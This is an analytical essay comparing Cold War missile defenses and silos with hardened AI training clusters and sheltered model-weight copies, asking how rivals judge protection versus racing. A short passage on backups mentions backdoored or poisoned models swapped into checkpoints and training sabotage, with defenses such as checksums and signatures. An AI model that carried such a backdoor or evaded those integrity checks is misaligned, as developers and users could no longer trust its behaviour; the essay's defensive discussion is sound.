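In March 1969, President Nixon replaced Johnson's Sentinel system, which would have put interceptors near major cities, with Safeguard. The new system would start by defending two fields of Minuteman missiles, the American long-range missiles in underground silos. Nixon told a news conference that a large defense of cities would be "more provocative", because it would make an American first strike look credible. It would also fail to protect the population, since even on the most optimistic projections 30 to 40 million Americans would still die.

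A defense of missile silos, by contrast, "need not be perfect", according to the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969). It only had to save enough missiles to deter an enemy. The University of Toronto's *Memorandum for the Minister* records Canadian officials' early judgment that Safeguard seemed less likely than Sentinel to escalate the arms race, because it mainly protected the American deterrent.

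Nixon was confident that Moscow would see his missile defense system as defensive. In November 1969, however, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, warned that the other side might expect a thin system to grow into one "facilitating a first strike". In July 1971 he argued that even the defensive sites guarding Minuteman missiles were the "nucleus of an area defense system", since they could protect other targets deep inside American territory. Unlike thicker silo walls, Nixon's interceptors and radars could protect whatever lay within their range and could be expanded into a wider defense.

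Semenov also had some reason to distrust what Americans said about the system's purpose. Nixon originally wanted 12 sites, which would have partly protected the whole country. In a conversation recorded in Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's documentary history, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that without a missile defense China could deter the president from helping to defend Taiwan. Nixon asked how long the United States would have a credible first-strike capability against China. Wheeler said it would last through the 1970s, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird thought it would last into the 1980s.

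In a March 1970 review that Burr reproduces, some officials claimed that a working missile defense would let Washington take actions against a nuclear-armed China that it would otherwise "deem too risky". China had so few missiles that even a thin defense might have stopped all those that survived an American first strike. The same interceptors could be much more frightening to a state with 20 warheads than to one with 1,000.

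### The 1972 treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972, put the distinction into law. It banned nationwide missile defense but let each country defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. According to a summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not combine into a regional shield.

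The treaty permitted 100 interceptors, the same number that caused trouble in the example above. They were tolerable because each group could defend only one area, 150 kilometers in radius, so a country that had lost most of its warheads in a first strike could aim the rest somewhere else.

Many of the other provisions addressed Semenov's fear that a thin system would become a thick one. Neither side could build launchers that reloaded rapidly, put interceptors at sea or in space, or upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to stop long-range ballistic missiles. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, because a radar in the interior could guide interceptors. Satellites could help check these rules, and the parties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide anything from them.

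Both governments also had practical reasons to sign. Soviet leaders had decided that a race in missile defenses was not in their interest, and the limits let them keep Galosh. Congress would pay for only a few American sites. Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, thought the American system was technically unworkable, partly because its radars could not tell warheads from balloon decoys. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to ban missile defenses completely, but Nixon turned him down. Smith had argued that without Soviet interceptors, American missiles that survived a first strike would reach their targets more easily.

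In 1974 the two countries signed a protocol that cut the number of areas each could defend to one. The Soviets kept their defenses around Moscow, and the Americans kept theirs at a Minuteman missile field in North Dakota. Congress voted to shut down the North Dakota site soon after it became fully operational in 1975, so the United States had no defense against long-range missiles for the next quarter of a century.

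### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield that would destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was a research program that included lasers and weapons in space. Soviet leaders immediately accused him of trying to deny their forces the ability to retaliate after an American first strike. American intelligence analysts applied the same reasoning to Soviet defenses. In a 1983 estimate they wrote that Moscow probably had little confidence in its defenses against a full attack but would see considerable value in them against an American retaliation "degraded" by a Soviet first strike.

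In private, the Soviet response was more complicated. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. For the first year or so, neither the political leaders nor the military took the scale of the American missile defense program into account in their plans. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of weapons such as lasers were unlikely before about 2000.

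Soviet weapons designers were much more enthusiastic about SDI. In July 1985 the leadership approved their proposal for two large missile defense and space weapons programs. Most of the projects in them already existed, and the industry was using SDI to get money for them. A government's alarm at a rival's protection may therefore reflect the interests of people who want a bigger budget, and it can set off an arms race even if the experts think the protection won't work.

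After the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet leaders asked for cheaper ways to defeat a missile shield. Engineers proposed shortening the time a missile's engines burned and rotating the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. One design gave the SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that a defense would face many targets soon after launch. Other plans involved attacking American satellites. Most of these measures used proven technology, but the Soviets postponed deploying them and would go ahead only if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty.

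Podvig credits these plans with giving Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate. They had insisted for years that they could not reduce offensive missiles unless the United States limited its defenses, but by late 1987 they had effectively dropped this demand, although Washington had made no concession on SDI. They became less alarmed once they were sure that they could get through the shield. Podvig concludes that SDI had obstructed arms control and strengthened the Soviet officials who favored confrontation.

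### After the treaty

President George W. Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001, that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, effective June 13, 2002. A few days after the withdrawal, workers broke ground on a missile defense site in Alaska that the treaty would have prohibited, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Washington said it was worried about small arsenals, such as North Korea's.

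Putin called the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after it took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In February 2004 Russia tested a glide warhead, which evades defenses by flying through the atmosphere for most of its journey. The project dated from the Soviet Union of the 1980s, but the government now presented it as an answer to American missile defense. Putin unveiled the finished weapon and several others in 2018, and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

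China responded mildly in public when the United States announced in 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, although China had more to fear from a small system than Russia did because its arsenal was much smaller. Beijing had already worried before the withdrawal that a limited defense might grow. China has since built many more missiles, and American defenses are probably one of several reasons.

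The dispute has sharpened since January 2025, when President Trump ordered a layered shield, later called Golden Dome, that includes interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called the project destabilizing. China's foreign ministry said separately that it would increase the risk of war in space, and urged Washington to abandon it.

Russian officials continued to criticize Golden Dome in 2026. In August Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said that the system included offensive strike capabilities despite its declared defensive purpose, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. In October Konstantin Vorontsov, an arms control official at the foreign ministry, told the General Assembly that the project showed the aggressive aims of American activity in space, the state broadcaster Vesti reported. Russia and Belarus also named Golden Dome in a joint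 statement against weapons in space, according to Fakti.bg's *Missile race! Russia and Belarus reject weapons in space*. On October 31 Vladimir Barbin, the ambassador to Denmark, said that putting parts of the system in Greenland could endanger strategic stability, according to Vesti.

These statements are also propaganda from a government that still has interceptors around Moscow. But the complaint has some substance, since an interceptor in orbit could probably destroy a satellite too. Some American critics agree with the conclusion. In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) object to the project on much the same grounds that McNamara and his critics raised against a heavy defense in the 1960s.

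### Why silos caused less trouble

In the same 1967 speech in which he warned against a heavy missile defense, McNamara boasted that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers "carefully protected below ground". He evidently did not expect this to frighten anyone. Moscow could see that the protection would make a surprise attack fail, and it could not help the United States survive Soviet retaliation. Silos were also fixed and visible to satellites, so each side knew how many the other had.

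When hardened silos did cause alarm, it was usually because of the missiles inside. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* listed the faster deployment of Soviet "hard ICBMs" (long-range missiles in hardened silos) beside the Moscow defense as developments that were forcing a decision on an American system. By 1972 Pentagon analysts feared that Soviet missiles could leave 300 or fewer Minutemen intact. A missile accurate enough to destroy silos is useful for a first strike whether or not its own silo is hard. The arms agreements of the 1970s reflected this concern by restricting increases in silo size, since a larger silo could hold a larger missile, while leaving each side free to harden its silos.

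The same thing happened in 2021, when researchers studying satellite images found about 300 new silos under construction in the deserts of western and northern China. The head of US Strategic Command called the expansion a breakout. Some analysts suggested, more reassuringly, that China might leave many silos empty to make an attacker waste warheads on them. Either way, Americans were reacting to the prospect of several hundred more missiles.

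States also protected missiles by moving them on trucks or trains. An attacker cannot easily hit a launcher that has driven away, so mobile missiles help a state retaliate, as hardened silos do. But they are hard to count. In 1985 the United States proposed a ban on mobile long-range missiles, partly because it doubted it could verify limits on them, and the START treaty of 1991 allowed limited numbers with inspections. Mobility could also alarm a rival during a crisis. Trucks leaving their garrisons might be seeking safety or preparing to launch, and satellite images would look much the same in either case.

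### Is a buried training cluster a silo or a shield?

A bunker around a training cluster is physically much more like a silo than a missile defense system, because it can't shoot down warheads. If A buried every AI chip it owned, all 1,000 of B's warheads could still reach A's cities. The bunker would also leave B with less to gain from a sudden attack, as in Mueller's argument for protecting American AI.

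But a missile can sit in a silo for decades without affecting the balance of power, as long as nobody attacks. A training cluster does its work in peacetime, and the rival is worried about what it will produce. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation", and they include a missile shield among the weapons it might lead to. If they are right, a bunker could protect the development of the kind of system that the ABM Treaty was meant to prevent.

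Suppose 400 of B's warheads would survive a first strike by A today. A's bunker for its AI cluster does not change that number. But if several years of protected research gave A a way to find B's hidden launchers, only 100 might survive, and 100 interceptors could then be enough to stop them. B would like to know how likely this is before the bunker is finished, but it can't count the military inventions a cluster might make possible the way it can count silos and interceptors.

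Semenov's worry about thin systems also applies to AI compute. A cluster too small to matter when its owner builds the bunker might matter a great deal after they fill the same halls with better chips. The ABM Treaty could deal with growth because new radars and launchers were large, slow to build and easy to see from above. An upgrade inside a mountain would be much harder for satellites to see, although new power lines and cooling equipment might reveal it.

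The comparison with missile defense exaggerates the danger in other respects. An interceptor's only use is to weaken a deterrent that the rival already has. An AI cluster might spend nearly all of its time on commercial software or medical research, and it would threaten the rival's deterrent only through discoveries that may never happen. Fearon expects a threatened state to adapt, as the Soviets planned to do against SDI.

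The Soviets had plenty of time to respond, though. Safeguard's first site was due four years after Nixon announced the program, and Velikhov's commission thought the exotic parts of SDI were more than 15 years away. The Soviets also knew roughly what kinds of weapons they had to defeat. A government facing an intelligence recursion might have only months, and would not know what to prepare for.

Missile silos and missile defenses don't produce anything, so the closest nuclear parallel to AI compute may be a plant that makes material for bombs. Such a plant deters nobody, but it can give its owner a deterrent later. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before China had a weapon. A more recent example is Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain. Iran disclosed it in September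 2009, after Western intelligence had found it, and Western governments took the secrecy and the location as evidence that Iran wanted a bomb. Iran said it had put the plant underground because it feared an attack. The United States bombed Fordow in June 2025.

Fordow does not settle how a buried cluster would look to a rival. Iran had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons, and inspectors can measure how far it has enriched its uranium. No treaty forbids the United States or China from training a powerful AI model, and no agreed measurement would show when a model had become a military danger. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so attacking their clusters would be far riskier than attacking Fordow. A Chinese or American government that shared Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence could treat the other's buried cluster as a valuable factory that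 was hard to destroy. One that shared Hendrycks's view would fear that its rival was building a shield, and would not know when the shield would be ready.

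## Can a rival tell protection from preparation for a race?

Governments can't observe one another's intentions, so they infer them from what others say, build and fund. A rival that discovers a hardened AI data center has to judge how likely a state seeking only safety would be to build one, compared with a state preparing for a race. Political scientists have studied this kind of inference for more than fifty years, mostly as it applies to armies and missiles.

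### Messages that cost something to send

According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, Jervis distinguished signals from indices in a 1970 book. A signal is a message that a government can easily send whether or not it is true. An index is behavior that is too hard to fake, or too much a part of what the government is. If Beijing announced that a new bunker would hold hospital records, the announcement would be a signal. The bunker's electricity supply would be an index, since training a frontier model takes a great deal of power.

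*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for leaders to send a costly signal. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs up front, as when they mobilize troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, though he acknowledged that real leaders do not always fit this result.

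A bunker is mostly a sunk cost. Because the owner cannot get the money back, a rival can conclude that the owner cares a lot about what is inside, but not why. A state that feared losing its industry to an attack might spend as much as one that wanted to finish a superintelligence undisturbed. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) argues that mobilizing troops both costs money and improves the chances of winning a war, and that leaders can bluff when his model includes both effects. Hardening similarly costs money and makes the owner harder to stop, whatever the owner's intent.

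### How a security seeker can show what it is

A gesture reassures a rival only if an expansionist state would give up more by making it than a peaceful one would. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, list some possible gestures from the work of Glaser and the political scientist Andrew Kydd. A state can cut its military spending, pass up easy chances to expand, or buy weapons that are mainly good for defense. Such steps would deprive an expansionist state of the means to attack, which a security seeker had no plans to use.

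Offensive realists, who think states have to assume the worst about one another, see a "Goldilocks problem" with gestures of reassurance. A frightened state will not make a gesture that leaves it badly exposed, but if the gesture is safe enough for a frightened state, an expansionist state will make it too, to deceive its rivals.

Kydd answered that the two sides can start small. In his game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and then choose again with more at stake. In Yoder and Haynes's illustration of the game, a peaceful player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. For a hostile player, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type loses 1 if it cooperates while the other defects, and gets nothing if both defect.

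Suppose each player thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other is peaceful, and expects peaceful players to cooperate in the first round and hostile ones to defect. If the first round has half the stakes of the second, a peaceful player that cooperates has a 20% chance of gaining 1 now and 2 later, and an 80% chance of losing 0.5, so it gains 0.2 on average. The table gives the same calculation for other stakes.

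| First-round stakes, as a share of the second round's | Peaceful player expects | Hostile player expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.28 from cooperating, 0.06 from defecting | 0.22 from cooperating, 0.12 from defecting | Hostile players cooperate too, to win trust they can abuse later |
| 50% | 0.20 from cooperating, 0.10 from defecting | 0.10 from cooperating, 0.20 from defecting | Only peaceful players cooperate, so cooperation is convincing |
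| 80% | 0.08 from cooperating, 0.16 from defecting | −0.08 from cooperating, 0.32 from defecting | Nobody cooperates |

With these payoffs, the gesture separates the two types when the first-round stakes are between 40% and about 67% of the second round's. Kydd showed that such a range always exists, however little the players trust each other. But it can be very narrow. If each player sees only a 5% chance that the other is peaceful, the first-round stakes have to be between 10% and about 11% of the second round's. Governments could hardly measure a concession over data centers that precisely.

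When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, cooperation reassured players most at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much weaker than his model implies. Even the best signals left players unsure of each other, and peaceful pairs often ended up competing. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, although in Kydd's theory players can make up for it by starting with smaller stakes.

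### How much should one bunker change a rival's mind?

Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 20% chance that another state is racing for a decisive advantage, and a 60% chance that a racing state would harden its main cluster. (These numbers are illustrative.) Out of 100 states like this one, 20 would be racing, and 12 of those would harden. If only 5% of the other 80 hardened, that would add 4 more. Then 12 of the 16 hardened states would be racing, so seeing the state harden its cluster should raise the rival's estimate from 20% to 75%.

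Now suppose that 30% of the states that are not racing would harden, because drones now strike data centers. That makes 24 hardened states that are not racing, instead of 4. Only 12 of the 36 hardened states are racing, so seeing a bunker should raise the rival's estimate only to 33%. An exposed cluster also becomes slightly less reassuring, because seeing no bunker should lower the estimate to about 13%, compared with about 10% in the first case.

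Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, similarly argues that when defense has the military advantage, every kind of state is drawn to defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives. A peaceful state then has to make large concessions to prove its intentions. If AI compute becomes easy to defend, rivals may learn less about a state's motives from whether it defends its compute.

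The probability of 0.6 may also be too high, because a racing state in a hurry might not wait for a bunker. If only 20% of racing states hardened, and 30% of the others did, then out of 100 states, 28 would harden and 4 of those would be racing. A rival that sees a bunker should then lower its estimate that the state is racing from 20% to 14%.

Even a rival that was certain a state was racing would not know whether that state was expansionist, since it might be racing out of fear. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser notes that a state seeking only security may buy offensive weapons, for instance to protect distant allies or retake lost territory. A state that feared being second might train the most capable models it could for similar reasons. Some states are both fearful and greedy, a type that Glaser argued in 1992 was missing from Jervis's spiral and deterrence models.

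### What a rival could look at

A rival can learn more from the details of a site than from the fact that it has been hardened, and one of the most informative details is the kind of attack the protection could stop. Light defenses against drones are easy to explain almost anywhere, but deep burial suggests that the builder fears a major power. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no defense could protect above-ground data centers from hypersonic missiles. They estimated that burying a project on this scale could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise its total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

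An owner that isn't preparing for a race might still put its AI compute deep underground. It might have bought an old mine cheaply, have a hostile neighbor with ballistic missiles, or have read that rivals were planning to sabotage its AI projects. A rival would probably know that the site was underground, because satellites can photograph tunnel entrances and piles of excavated rock, but it would have more trouble working out how strong the roof was.

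The site's use matters even more, and a rival would fear frontier training most. But training is also normal business for an AI company because it needs new models to sell. A rival can look for clues from outside in the site's electricity use. Customer demand tends to rise and fall with the working day, while a large training run draws power around the clock. The owner can unintentionally blur this difference by training models at night on chips that serve customers by day.

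Spare chips and a private power plant suggest that the owner means to keep working after an attack. They are also ordinary commercial precautions, because chips fail, demand has peaks, and developers often build their own generators rather than wait years for a grid connection. A rival can easily see a power plant from above, but not chips in a warehouse. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead. Washington activates its sabotage plans, although China was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

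Extra underground space may be a better sign of preparation for a race than spare equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues think that adding ten times as many chips to a finished underground site would be prohibitively difficult. An owner that planned to expand would therefore have to dig the extra halls and cooling tunnels at the start. A rival could compare how much rock was excavated with the size of the announced project, though a commercial developer might also dig extra space in the hope of finding more customers.

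Secrecy alone doesn't show that a developer is preparing for a race, because every AI developer has secrets to protect from thieves. The threat of sabotage also encourages secrecy. AI Frontiers points out that a state would have reason to spread false information understating its progress to avoid being attacked. A rival can usually tell that a site is secret, but not what the secret is. A sudden change in openness may reveal more. If a company that used to publish its research and show visitors around stopped doing so, a rival could reasonably ask why.

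Military ownership makes a site look more threatening, but it can follow from protection itself, since armed forces usually operate the missile defenses that a site might need. A military project can also have a defensive purpose that outsiders would struggle to believe. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science" for the American nuclear laboratories in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The factory would run large numbers of AI agents to find out what new threats an enemy could invent. They argue that nobody can predict what 100,000 such agents would discover without running them. A Chinese analyst would correctly see a nuclear weapons laboratory using AI to search for military breakthroughs.

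Rivals can often learn who owns an American site from contracts, budgets and company announcements. Chinese sites are harder to judge, because outsiders have less access to such records and the state can require private companies to help it.

Timing could be the most alarming detail. A government that rushed to protect its main cluster just before a leap in AI capability would look as though it knew the leap was coming. The KGB's list of warning signs in the 1980s reflected the same idea, because it mostly covered sudden changes. But a much more capable model is also worth much more to thieves and saboteurs, so an innocent owner would want better protection at the same moment. A rival could date the construction quite well from satellite images, but would have more trouble dating the leap, which the developer might not announce for months. A bunker that took years to build also reflects a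 decision made long before, so a rival could think the timing was planned when it was coincidental.

Rivals could easily overestimate how much evidence these details provide. Suppose burial, private power, secrecy and military guards are each twice as common among racing states as among others. If the four were independent, a rival that initially saw a 20% chance that the owner was racing would raise its estimate to 33% after seeing one of them, 50% after two and 80% after all four. But an owner that feared a powerful enemy would probably do all four, whether or not it was racing. In that case they amount to one piece of evidence, and the rival's estimate should stay near 33%.

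### How software blurs the line

A data center that serves customers can start training a new model without any visible change to the building, because the same chips can do both jobs with different software. Some training is also hard to tell from ordinary use even at close range. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results, so many of the chips used for training are running a model much as they would for a customer.

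A rival's judgment about a site goes out of date, so analysts who correctly concluded in 2026 that a fortified campus was serving businesses would have to keep checking for as long as it stood. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. This creates problems for arms control through its effect on the information states need to design agreements, but dual use does not by itself prevent arms control. By that standard AI compute is a hard case, because an outsider most needs to know which program is running.

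Buildings and chips can also be a poor guide to AI progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent considerably less on its R1 model, released in January 2025, than American developers spent on theirs. According to AI Frontiers, officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A rival that watched only the largest hardened sites could be alarmed by a harmless one and miss a dangerous method developed in an ordinary building.

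### What would still be visible

Software can change what chips do, but it cannot add chips or electricity. The 5 to 10 megawatt underground sites that Russian experts expect by 2031 could not train a model that needed a gigawatt, no matter who controlled them. So a rival could safely ignore most buried data centers and concentrate on the few with enough power for frontier training. DeepSeek's success weakens this rule but does not overturn it, because a developer with a better method and a hundred times more chips would still have a large advantage over one with only the method.

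Analysts can also try a commercial service, estimate how many customers it has and work out roughly how many chips it needs. If the known business accounted for most of a site's electricity, the owner could not move all the chips to a secret training run without slowing the service or shutting it down. If the business accounted for only a tenth, a rival would know that something else was using the rest, though that could be harmless work such as medical research.

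Rivals can also see the kind of protection, its location and its rough size. A country that put nets and jammers over many scattered commercial sites would look different from one that built a single gigawatt cluster inside a mountain, guarded by soldiers, with no known customers. In Jervis's terms, a rival could distinguish these two postures. It would struggle with the large, profitable, partly hardened sites in between, which are probably the ones companies will want to build.

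### Why governments misread each other

Governments also draw worse conclusions than their evidence supports. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis 1968) proposes that decision-makers fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous, and overlook that evidence for their own theory may fit other theories equally well. An official who thinks China is racing may take a bunker as proof without asking whether a frightened or cautious China would have built one too. In the example above, that official would be using the 0.6 without considering the 30%.

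Jervis also thought that governments see others as more centralized and coordinated than they are. This could matter a great deal for AI, because competing private companies build most of the sites in the United States. Suppose 20 companies each independently have a 5% chance of hardening a large site for ordinary business reasons. The chance that at least one does so is 64%, even if Washington has no plan. Suppose also that a rival puts the chance of an American race at 20%, and thinks a racing government would harden a site of its own 60% of the time. If the rival treats the country as a single builder, it will assume a 5% chance of seeing a hardened site without a race, and seeing one will raise its estimate of a race to 75%. If it accounts for all 20 companies, its estimate should rise only to 25%.

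Generous and his coauthors show how easy the mistake is to make. They write that China already has "a tight integration" between its AI companies and its military, while American laboratories have little ability to use the best models for many important defense needs. The claim has some basis, since they cite research on how the Chinese military uses civilian AI. But they know the American delays and procurement rules in detail and see mainly the results on the Chinese side. Chinese officials who read about American companies signing defense contracts could likewise conclude that the United States has tightly integrated its AI companies and military while China lags behind.

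Jervis argued that governments also tend to overlook their own part in provoking behavior they dislike. People who have spent a long time on a plan tend to assume that others will understand its purpose. A team that had worked for three years on protecting a site from drones might never imagine that foreigners would see another purpose in the work.

Different parts of a government may also look at different evidence. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, examined more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports on how British officials judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that intelligence agencies tended to infer intentions from counts of weapons, while leaders relied more on their own theories and on vivid impressions from, for example, personal meetings. For AI, intelligence agencies might count chips, megawatts and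 tunnels, while a president might pay more attention to a technology executive's boast or a friendly dinner with a foreign leader. Hawkish officials are the people a peaceful state most needs to convince, but Yarhi-Milo also argues that they tend to explain away even reassuring gestures that involve real sacrifice.

Military planners have a professional reason to assume the worst. Generous and his coauthors call it "a reasonable guess" that adversaries are using AI agents on supercomputers, or soon will be, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week. They cite no evidence for the figure, but they use it to argue that the United States needs a comparable machine. Glaser thinks assuming the worst goes wrong when it changes what a government believes about a rival, because uncertainty alone is not evidence that the rival is hostile.

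As Jervis recognized, a government may still act on a small probability if the stakes are high enough. If it thinks ignoring a racing state would be a hundred times worse than confronting a peaceful one, it should act whenever the chance of a race is above about 1%, and hardly any detail of a data center could reassure it. If it thinks a needless confrontation could bring nuclear war, the two mistakes may look about equally bad, and it should act only if a race is more likely than not, so it would act on an estimate of 75% but not 33%.

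## Do sheltered copies of model weights raise the same fear?

A bunker for a training cluster takes years to dig, and satellites can photograph the work. A copy of a model's weights is perhaps a few terabytes, so it fits on a few drives in a bank vault, needs no cooling, and rivals may never notice it. They can assume that copies exist, though, because training software routinely saves them. They are more likely to worry about how much a surviving copy would help its owner after an attack, and whether the owner has also made the weights impossible to steal.

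### What a copy brings back

A copy preserves finished training but is useless without chips, so its value depends on what hardware the owner has left.

Suppose a training run needs 90 days, and an enemy strikes the cluster on day 60. The developer has a spare cluster that runs at a quarter of the speed. If the strike destroys the main cluster and the developer kept no copy of the weights, it has to start again on the spare, which takes 360 days. If a copy survived, the remaining 30 days of work take 120 days on the spare. If the main cluster was in a bunker and survived with its power and cooling intact, the run finishes in 30 days. The table gives the number of days from the strike to the end of training for this strike, an earlier one and a later one.

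| | Strike on day 10 | Strike on day 60 | Strike on day 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy, spare cluster only | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Copy and spare cluster | 320 | 120 | 20 |
| Main cluster survives in a bunker | 80 | 30 | 5 |

The day-60 strike therefore delays the model by 330 days if there is no copy, by 90 days if there is one, and not at all if the bunker holds. A recent copy removes almost three-quarters of the delay. A developer that moved copies off the site only once a week could lose up to seven more days of training, which would take 28 days to redo on the spare cluster.

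A copy shortens the period in which a strike on this run would cause a six-month delay, Delaney's test of sabotage, from the whole run to its first 30 days. Copies therefore give a rival a reason to attack early, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay based on a quantitative model of strikes on AI compute, describes a similar problem with attacks on chips, where early strikes do the most damage but the evidence that might justify them comes late.

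A copy is worth much less without spare chips. If the developer in the example had no second cluster and needed 180 days to replace the first, it would finish 210 days after the strike with a copy and 270 days without one. So it matters how many chips an attacker could destroy. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* counts only several dozen targets, but estimates that even extensive strikes would cause a delay of only about one to five years, because new chips soon outnumber the destroyed ones and a government could give nine-tenths of the surviving compute to its leading developer. The essay's figures assume that the victim keeps racing, whatever the expense or sacrifice. On the same assumptions, the owner of a sheltered copy would probably find chips to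 load it onto.

An attacker could do more lasting harm by destroying the few factories that make and package advanced chips. By the essay's estimate, this would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years, and sheltered copies of model weights would not restore it.

Copies of the weights are most useful once a model is finished. If a rival strikes the day after training ends, a developer with a sheltered copy still has the whole model and has lost only the chips to run it on. With a cluster a quarter of the size, it could run only 2,500 of the 10,000 AI researchers that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagined. The rival can't expect to erase the model, but it can still slow the owner's use of it. A bunker that protected both the chips and the weights would prevent the rival from doing either.

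### Ordinary reasons to keep copies

Developers have reasons unrelated to a race for keeping copies of model weights. A fire can destroy a storage room, and a fault can corrupt a file. War can also cause data loss, as some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf found in 2026.

Ransomware is another reason to keep sheltered copies. Criminals break into a network, encrypt the victim's files and demand money to unlock them. According to AATMF, an independent catalogue of attacks on AI systems, developers often keep weights on storage that favors speed over frequent backups, and they rarely back up training checkpoints as carefully as companies back up their working databases. AATMF rates immutable backups, which nobody can alter after they are made, as a critical defense. It also warns that ransomware gangs increasingly copy the data before encrypting it, so a victim with good backups can still face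 a threat to leak or sell the model.

A developer may need more than the weights to recover. AvePoint's *Can You Back Up an AI Model?* recommends also saving the configuration, the test results and the state of the data. AvePoint has a commercial interest in this advice, but a developer that had lost its settings would struggle to resume a training run.

A backup can also preserve sabotage. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden back doors in models, warns that an attacker could train a poisoned model separately and swap it for the real one. It recommends checksums, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file, and a digital signature on each checkpoint. These would catch a swap, but not sabotage of the training itself. If a saboteur began corrupting a run on day 40 and the developer noticed on day 60, the developer would have to return to the day-40 copy and repeat 20 days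 of work, even if the cluster were undamaged. Delaney points out that China might only have to claim that it had planted a back door. The United States might then be unable to trust its own models with military work, however many copies it had.

Published security advice focuses more on theft than on loss. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five levels of protection, the highest meant to hold off the most capable states. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Delaney works, finds that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers and calls for one. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts what mattered most. A government policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing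 weights came eighth. Backups were not in the top ten, probably because engineers already regard them as routine.

Developers routinely copy model weights whether or not they are racing, so finding a copy gives a rival almost no evidence of a race. Finding the copy stored with enough idle chips to run the model would be stronger evidence.

### Protection against theft

Protecting weights against loss makes them harder to protect against theft, because it means keeping more copies in more places, and each copy could be stolen. Encrypting the copies helps, but an owner that loses the key can no longer use them.

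A copy in a vault puts a rival at a disadvantage only if the rival attacks, while strong secrecy does so immediately, because the rival can no longer see how much progress the owner has made or catch up by stealing the result. A government with spies inside a project could find out that a frightening rumor was false. Without them, it would have to guess, and its military planners would probably overestimate the owner's progress.

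Delaney argues that a lagging country that could still steal weights deep into an intelligence recursion might never face a large gap, and so might never need to strike. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney went further and called the theft of weights "arguably a type of maiming attack," since it narrows the gap between states just as sabotage does. Theft does this without bombing, and the victim keeps its model. This fits Delaney's advice to supporters of MAIM not to aim for RAND's highest security level. Lower security would also make rivals' cyberattacks more effective, so rivals would be less likely to resort to missiles.

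But stolen weights might not close the gap. Delaney notes that China's shortage of chips could leave it behind even if it had the same models as the United States. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* assumes that China has about 14% of the world's AI compute, falling to 9% by the time of a strike. With so few chips, China could run far fewer copies of a stolen model than its American owner could, and would be slower to train a successor.

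The strongest reply is that weak security lets in criminals and terrorists as well as the governments one might want to reassure. RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organization and warns that a thief would have an almost unrestrained ability to abuse them. A criminal group could do a lot of harm with one copy of a model good at hacking, and a terrorist group with one good at designing diseases. Neither would need the thousands of copies that a state would want for research.

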